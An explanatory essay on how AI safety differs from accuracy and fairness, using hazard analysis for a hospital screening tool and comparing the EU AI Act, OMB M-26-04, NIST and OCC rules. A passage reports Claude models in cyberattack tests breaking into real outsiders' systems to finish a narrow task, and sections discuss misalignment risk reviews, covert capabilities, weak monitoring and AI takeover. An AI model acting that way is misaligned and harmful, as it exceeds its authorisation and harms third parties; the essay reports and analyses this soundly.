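Something similar could happen at the hospital if the tool is specified to flag a patient only when it detects signs of disease. It would then not flag a patient whose scan is too blurred to read. If the booking software is specified to discharge unflagged patients, she would be sent home without anyone having checked her for disease, even though both programs met their specifications.

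Even if the specifications were wrong, and a reliable system with a complete specification would be safe, engineers would still have to find out what a complete specification must contain. Leveson's better argument is that reliability and safety can conflict. A machine that stops whenever something looks wrong is safer but less reliable. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher. People can also be unreliable and safe. Operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not suit the situation, while those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed their training and the accident happened anyway.

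Leveson separates a system's purpose from the constraints on how it achieves that purpose. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, but it must do so without poisoning its neighbours. A plant can produce chemicals very reliably while it leaks. The surest way to meet a constraint may be not to run the system at all, just as the surest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion is not to build the bomb.

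Her argument is about reliability, which is narrower than trustworthiness. Nobody had good reason to rely on the lander's signals to decide when to cut the engines, so the lander was arguably untrustworthy as well as unsafe. To separate safety from trustworthiness, we need cases where a system does its task well and still causes harm.

### Accurate systems that do harm, and inaccurate ones that don't

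Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. Claude models were taking tests of their ability to attack computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models did harm with the skill being tested, by gaining unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders.

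The incidents resemble the loss of the lander, but the wrong configuration does not fully explain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) repeats a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the misconfiguration was the best explanation and later retreated from that claim. The remedy depends on the cause. Disconnecting the test environment prevents a repeat of the four incidents, but it does not make a model less willing to do harm to finish a task.

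The table lists these incidents alongside other cases. The job candidates come from the audit of hiring decisions described earlier, and the remaining examples are invented but realistic.

| | Case | Why the properties differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but unsafe | Claude models break into real systems during a test | They are good at the task but reach the wrong target |
| Accurate but unsafe | A chatbot gives correct laboratory advice to someone who wants to spread a disease | A wrong answer would have been safer |
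| Inaccurate but safe | An app misnames a third of garden birds | Nobody comes to harm by believing it |
| Biased without physical danger | GPT-3.5-turbo prefers job candidates with White names | Candidates lose interviews, but nobody is injured |
| Safe only because it refuses too much | A medical chatbot declines 95 of 100 questions | It gives almost no bad advice and almost no help |

The bird app's error rate would be deadly in an app that identified edible mushrooms. The medical chatbot may also be less safe than it looks. If three of the 95 people it turned away had chest pain and waited until morning because they got no answer, its refusals did harm that a count of harmful answers would miss.

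### How a safety assessment works

A safety assessment starts from the harms people want to avoid and works backwards to whatever could cause them, while a performance test counts the system's wrong outputs. According to MIT News, aerospace engineers created this way of assessing safety in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, which were too dangerous to improve by waiting for accidents.

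The hospital would begin by listing hazards, meaning situations that can lead to harm. An ill patient might go home untreated, or a healthy one might have a biopsy she doesn't need. Booking clerks and nurses should help write the list, because they know about problems that the tool's developers have never seen.

The hospital then traces the causes of each hazard. An ill patient may go home because the tool missed her illness, her scan was unreadable, a doctor dismissed a correct flag, or a letter went to an old address. A performance test measures only the first of these causes, and its results don't cover unreadable scans if the testers left them out.

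The next step is to assess severity and likelihood. Suppose that unflagged patients go home and that a biopsy seriously harms 1 patient in 100. Suppose also that for every 10,000 patients with readable scans, another 100 have unreadable ones, and that 10 of those 100 are ill.

| Hazard | Patients affected | Chance of serious harm | Expected number seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patient goes home after a miss | 160 | 25% | 40 |
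| Ill patient goes home after an unreadable scan | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Healthy patient has a biopsy after a false alarm | 450 | 1% | 4.5 |

The last step is to add safeguards, and removing a hazard is usually better than warning people about it. Sending every unreadable scan to a doctor removes the second hazard almost entirely without changing the tool. Misses are harder to deal with because the 160 missed patients are among 8,710 unflagged ones, but half of them are among the 1,790 unflagged patients in group B. Recalling those 1,790 people for an examination would find 80 missed patients, whereas recalling 1,790 unflagged patients at random would find about 33. Recalling the group B patients would reduce the number of people seriously harmed by misses from 40 to about 21, although the tool's accuracy would still be 93.9%.

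The hospital must then repeat the assessment, because safeguards create new hazards. For example, 1,790 extra appointments could delay care for the patients the tool did flag. NIST also recommends simulation, monitoring during use and a way to shut the system down. It says risks of serious injury or death should get the most urgent attention.

A safety assessment also gives more weight to rare events than an average does. Suppose an AI agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 tasks. Nine cost $1 each and one costs $100, for a total of $109. A newer version makes only five mistakes in the same number of tasks, but one still costs $100, so the total is $104. The error rate has halved, but the harm has fallen by less than 5%. If people give the new version twice as many tasks, the harm rises to $208, almost double the original total.

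Real costs seem to be similarly uneven. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026) estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 programming sessions at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total cost, and the costliest 10% for 57%. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the worst one would typically cost about $10,000 according to one of the two statistical curves that best fit the data, and $760,000 according to the other. The sessions recorded so far can't show which curve is right, and more tests of the same size wouldn't either.

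Safety assessments also have a serious weakness, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a hazard that nobody has thought of. The lander's designers could have listed the effect of the legs on the engine software as a hazard, but didn't. Estimates for events that have never happened are also partly guesswork, so a table of expected harms can look more exact than it is.

### When a system is safe because it can't do much

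The same method applies to catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines risks including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It describes specific ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, then argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if it existed. The report must also claim that its list of threats is sufficient, which is the hardest part of any hazard analysis to prove.

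METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

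The people who judged the models safe in this narrow sense did so because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. They did not think anyone had shown that the models were well behaved. A weak model can still produce a made-up birthday or drug dose, so the finding is not a reason to trust the models' output.

METR (2026) had used similar reasoning in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that Anthropic's models would automate research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, but still agreed with that conclusion because other evidence showed that the model was not capable enough.

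This kind of safety disappears as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A more capable model may well be more accurate, and so more trustworthy for many uses, but its capability weakens the main argument for its safety.

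Skorburg (2026) makes a related argument in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the unreliability of AI agents protects people from an AI takeover for now. If an agent tried to seize power, greater reliability would make it more dangerous because it would be more likely to succeed. Driverless cars, however, become safer as they become more reliable, because their mistakes cause crashes. Skorburg reports that Waymo's cars had travelled over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

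The October review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The finding covers only catastrophes, so it is compatible with the four break-ins, which did real harm on a much smaller scale.

### Whether accuracy and bias belong to safety

A chatbot that wrongly tells someone to stop taking a heart drug may kill that person simply because its answer is false. A lender's biased model may wrongly refuse a family the loan they need to keep their home. It seems perverse to treat safety as a separate matter from inaccuracy or unfairness in these cases. Leveson's definition supports this objection because it includes financial losses. NIST's list also supports it because it includes safety among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

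The objection is right about the heart drug. False medical advice is a safety problem under every definition discussed here, so a safety assessment of a medical chatbot has to include its error rate. It also has to consider how people use the answers. A false answer does less harm if a pharmacist checks it before the patient acts on it, just as the tool's 160 misses do less harm when everyone sees a specialist.

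Whether the refused loan is a safety problem depends on the definition. Guide 51 and TS 5723 seem to exclude it unless it leads to illness or damage, while Leveson's wider definition can include it. Even under that definition, a regulator needs to measure both bias and harm, because neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose one bank wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, and another wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 in one group and none in the other. The first bank shows no group bias but wrongs 200 people, while the second is biased but wrongs 50.

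Treating accuracy and safety as one concept hides conflicts between them. A tool that scores 94 for accuracy and 60 for safety averages 77, and the average stays the same if a change raises accuracy to 98 and lowers safety to 56. Merging the concepts can also cause organisations to lose skills. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) recounts how the agency built an extensive safety programme for its early space projects, then replaced many of the programme's very effective practices with reliability engineering and methods from industries that had different needs. An organisation that treats safety as a by-product of accuracy could lose its hazard analysts in the same way.

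Treating safety as a separate question also has drawbacks. If one team measures accuracy and another considers only catastrophes, both may overlook what happens to a family denied a loan. Calling a harm "not a safety issue" can also make it sound trivial, especially in a company where safety problems can stop a release but fairness problems can't.

Research on trustworthiness already tends to leave safety out. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and compared them with the characteristics in ISO's trustworthiness standard. Transparency appeared in 21 papers and safety in three. Safety was a prominent measure of trustworthiness in only one paper, a mathematical treatment. Mehrotra and colleagues ask whether safety is too vague to establish, and whether it makes sense to study a system's trustworthiness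 without it.

The count is weaker evidence that safety is neglected than it first appears. The researchers began with papers that used the word "trustworthiness", so they would have missed safety research that did not use it. Much of that research also appears at other conferences. Reliability also appeared in only three papers, although few people would call it marginal to trustworthiness. Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly describe any method of verification or validation, so the lack of checking was not specific to safety.

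The question about vagueness is easier to answer for some systems than for others. The hospital knows what follows each output, so it can say who gets hurt, how often and how. The developer of a general chatbot can never make a complete list of hazards, because it doesn't know whether an answer about heart drugs will go to a pharmacist, a novelist or a patient. A hospital that gives the same chatbot one job, such as drafting letters that a doctor signs, can make a much better list. The hospital should include every serious harm it can think of, whether or not a standard would call it a safety problem. It should keep the accuracy and bias results separate, as evidence about how likely each harm is.

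## What laws and purchasing rules require

So far the hospital has decided what to test. The law will require the company that sells the tool to test for certain things. The European Union has a statute, the AI Act, but its main duties do not apply yet. The US federal government has no comparable statute and relies on conditions in its own contracts, a voluntary guide from NIST and advice to bank examiners.

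### Who must comply with the EU AI Act

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. The screening tool would normally also count as high-risk, because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device that an outside body must usually assess before sale.

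Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The hospital, as a deployer, has fewer. The provider must write technical documentation that shows the system complies and allows the authorities to check this. For regulated products, this check is part of the approval procedure they already go through, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

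### Data and bias checks

Article 10 covers training data, test data and validation data, which developers use to tune a model before its final test. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires the provider to have procedures that cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what gaps it has and what it is supposed to measure. The last item addresses the fault in the American care software, whose makers used cost as a measure of need.

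The data must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative" of the people it will serve. It must also reflect where and in what setting the system will be used, so scans from one country's hospitals might not be enough for a tool sold in another. Errors and gaps must be as few as possible. The Commission's summary of the article omits that qualification and says data must be free of errors, but the summary has no legal force. The qualification is sensible because nobody could certify a large data set as perfect, and models can work despite some random mistakes.

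The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article stresses cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This would happen if the hospital investigated only the patients the tool flagged, and the supplier trained the next version on the results.

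A 40% miss rate in group B clearly affects health, but Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups. It also doesn't specify whether to compare miss rates, precision or the share of patients flagged. These usually can't all be equal across groups, so two providers could choose different measures and both believe they had complied.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

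The article sets no minimum score. A miss rate is surely a relevant metric for a screening tool, though, so declaring 93.9% accuracy alone is probably not enough. Article 13, on the instructions, also requires performance figures for specific groups where appropriate. A buyer who receives only an overall percentage has reason to ask why the other figures are missing.

For robustness, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through backup systems. For cybersecurity, the provider must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models. One difficulty is that "as resilient as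 possible" sets no clear stopping point, since an engineer can nearly always add another backup.

### Risk management

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires something close to the safety assessment described earlier. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, adopt measures against them and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Because fundamental rights are included, a wrongly refused loan can count as a harm even if nobody is injured. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It should first try to remove a risk through design, then add safeguards for what remains, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", a standard similar to the tolerable risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

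The provider must test the system before sale, using metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. This prevents the provider from seeing the results and then picking the measure that makes the system look best. The hospital should ask for the thresholds, because the provider chooses them and may weigh a missed illness differently than the hospital's doctors would.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by giving technical information. The screening tool's provider can warn the hospital against sending home patients the tool didn't flag, but it can't change the hospital's booking rules.

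### Human oversight

The Act deals with users' reliance on a system in *Article 14 human oversight*. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this requirement as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

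Knowing that AI makes mistakes is weak protection against relying on it too much. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even doctors who had trained in evaluating AI output. A provider could supply clear warnings without knowing how often doctors rely on its system too much. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors catch the system's mistakes will have to measure how often they do.

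In 2026 the EU also weakened a related duty, which required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### European standards

Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" need technical detail before an engineer can apply them. The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply it in ten areas:

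- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies

The request lists accuracy, data quality and human oversight as separate subjects, so evidence about one will not be enough to judge the others. It does not list bias separately, although the standards bodies are drafting a document on it.

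Following the standards is voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirements. An authority that disagrees must prove that the system doesn't meet them.

Progress on the standards has been slow. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021. In July 2026, a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed EN 18286, on quality management, as published. Standards on bias (prEN 18283), datasets (prEN 18284), risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development. So was a standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, which would be especially relevant to a tool that reads scans.

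The published standard, which covers quality management, is the least useful for the hospital's questions. It concerns how a company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still sell a tool that misses 40% of ill patients in one group. Publication alone also doesn't create the presumption of compliance, which requires the Commission's review and citation in the Official Journal.

Suppliers may advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions too different from those of the Act, so it asked for a new quality management standard. Certification may show that a supplier is well organised, but not that it meets the Act's requirements.

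### The delay

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, says that delays to the standards and to national supervision had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to Cobalt, another law firm.

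The screening tool would probably count as a regulated product, so its supplier would have until August 2028 to comply. The supplier's duties could also shrink, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases. In the meantime, a hospital that wants the evidence described in Articles 9, 10 and 15 can require it in the purchase contract.

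### Using sensitive data to find bias

A hospital can't compare miss rates between ethnic groups without knowing which patients belong to which group. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These new groups may carry out such checks but don't have to.

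An organisation may use the data to correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised or artificial records, would be inadequate. It must protect the data, control who sees it and record why it was needed. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The EU extended the permission because deployers' actions can also cause bias, and systems outside the high-risk category can discriminate too. The change helps a hospital that wants to run its own audit, but Article 4a forbids giving other parties access to the data. The hospital could tell the supplier that the tool misses 40% of ill patients in group B, but it couldn't use this permission to send the supplier the patients' records. Under the deletion rule, the hospital may also have to collect the information again to test an updated version.

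### Arguments about the Act

The legal scholar Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the recent amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only bought itself time. The amendments to Article 10 support this description because they mostly move the rule on sensitive data and leave the quality requirements unchanged.

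Supporters see that continuity as a strength. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Commission argues for the original Act on the grounds that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to tell whether the system treated her unfairly, and the Commission considers earlier laws insufficient to deal with this.

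Others could make the opposite complaint, that the Act requires too little because it leaves developers to decide how much inequality or inaccuracy is acceptable. Both complaints are hard to assess until the standards are finished, because "sufficiently representative" could mean adding a few lines to a report or spending two more years collecting scans. The delay is easier to defend, because enforcing vague duties without the promised technical guidance would have favoured companies with large legal departments. However, people affected by these systems must wait longer for the Act's protection.

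### What US agencies must ask of language models

The main US federal purchasing rule covers language models and deals chiefly with truthfulness and political slant. It is Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and operate. The memorandum implements a July 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

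The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of an ideology. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

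Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to include both principles in new contracts for language models, and to add them to existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. In every purchase, an agency must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, known risks and test scores
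- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that needs more assurance can ask for enhanced disclosures, including training steps that affect factual accuracy, the standing instructions given to the model, the kinds of output that filters block, and changes made by a reseller. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, such as OMB's example of pairs of prompts on political topics. Where practicable, agencies should avoid making vendors reveal sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour.

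The contract should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. The agency can then terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Unless OMB extends it, the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin.

The minimum disclosures are weak evidence of neutrality. A vendor could supply all four without ever testing its model for slant, because the card doesn't have to include any particular test. The enhanced disclosures are much more informative, but the vendor chooses the test, and the memorandum sets no passing score. An agency should ask which topics and prompts the test used and who graded it, since all three can change the result.

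The administration defends the rule on the grounds that agencies need reliable answers free from ideological agendas. The surveys described earlier give this some support, because users from both parties saw a lean towards Democratic views in most models. The rule is also milder than the order's title suggests, since agencies mostly ask for documents and give vendors a chance to correct a fault before ending the contract.

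The main objection is that neutrality has no agreed definition, so officials could threaten to terminate a contract over answers they merely dislike. Researchers who consider political neutrality impossible would expect this problem with any such rule. A published test with a fixed threshold would limit officials' discretion, though someone would still have to choose its topics. The word "intentionally" is also a problem, because a developer may not know that its training data has produced a slant, and an agency would find it hard to prove intent.

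### Two meanings of "unbiased"

The EU requires checks for bias that could threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. OMB's "Unbiased AI Principles" concern truthfulness and ideology, so a system could satisfy one set of rules and fail the other.

If a language model shortlists job applicants and prefers White names, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, EU law would require the provider to look for this preference and reduce it, because hiring is a high-risk use. M-26-04 doesn't clearly cover this case, although other American laws against discrimination still apply to employers. If a chatbot writes excellent speeches for one political party and poor ones for its rival, that could breach the American neutrality principle. Article 10 would not normally apply, because drafting speeches is not in itself a high-risk use.

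More than one of these rules may also apply to a single contract. As part of the enhanced disclosures, an agency can ask a vendor to disclose any changes it made to comply with the regulations of a government other than the US federal government, which would include changes made to reduce discrimination under the AI Act or a US state law. Having to disclose a change doesn't make it a violation. A vendor might still worry that an official would see a correction for group bias as an ideological judgment, and could reduce that risk by publishing the error rates before and after the change.

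### The revision of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary, but it is the fullest federal account of the properties a buyer should check. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, the online version still had the original summary, under a notice that a revision was in progress.

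If NIST interprets the instruction narrowly, it would delete some phrases but keep "fair, with harmful bias managed" among the seven characteristics. If it interprets the instruction broadly, it might also drop the advice to report results separately for different segments of the data. Developers who used the guide as a checklist would then be less likely to discover a problem like group B's.

The argument for the change is that a technical guide should not promote contested social policies. The argument against it is that the deleted terms describe real ways AI can do harm, and that a guide which changes with each administration is a poor basis for long-term testing. The first argument justifies removing slogans but not tests, because a guide can include measuring miss rates by group without promoting a contested policy, and a false answer is an accuracy problem whether or not it is called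 misinformation.

### What bank examiners look at

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The framework uses the new official term for AI, "super intelligence". It applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Other models, which would include a conventional credit-scoring formula, remain under the OCC's separate guidance on model risk.

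Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's sixteen components, which are grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners can look at what a system may do, what would happen if it failed, who is accountable and how the bank tests it. Data checks can cover quality, origin and representativeness. Human oversight can mean approving each action beforehand or monitoring the system with a practical ability to intervene. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious damage.

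The OCC grades an AI system's risk more by its consequences, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it affects risks that banks already manage, such as bad loans and breaches of the law. This is sensible as long as someone at the bank still checks for faults specific to AI, such as hallucination.

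The OCC's framework does not itself require banks to demonstrate anything. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The OCC kept the framework flexible because the technology changes quickly and banks differ in size and risk, but this flexibility creates uncertainty. Although a careless bank can point out that none of the framework is enforceable, a cautious one will probably prepare for examiners' questions, since Morrison Foerster notes that the framework shows what they may consider. Existing law, including the ban on discrimination in lending, still applies to all banks.

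### The rules compared

The table covers only what each text itself requires or recommends, and leaves out other laws on discrimination, medical devices and consumer protection.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | M-26-04, language models | NIST framework (2023) | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding on agencies until December 2027, and on vendors by contract | Voluntary | Advice to examiners |
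| Who supplies the evidence | Mainly the provider | The vendor | Any organisation that chooses to | The bank, when examined |
| Accuracy | Declared level and metrics | Truthfulness; test scores on request | Evidence that the system does its intended job | Testing and monitoring |
| Group bias | Checks for harmful or unlawful bias | No specific requirement | Harmful bias managed | Representative data; existing law |
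| Political slant | No specific requirement | Neutrality; test results on request | Not among the seven characteristics | Not among the sixteen components |
| Data | Relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible | Model, system or data card | Test data that represents real use | Quality, origin and representativeness |
| User reliance | Overseers can stay aware of over-reliance | User guides; source citations on request | People and system assessed together | Human approval or monitoring |
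| Safety | Remaining risk judged acceptable | No separate test | Life, health, property and environment protected | Consequences of failure, including rare events |
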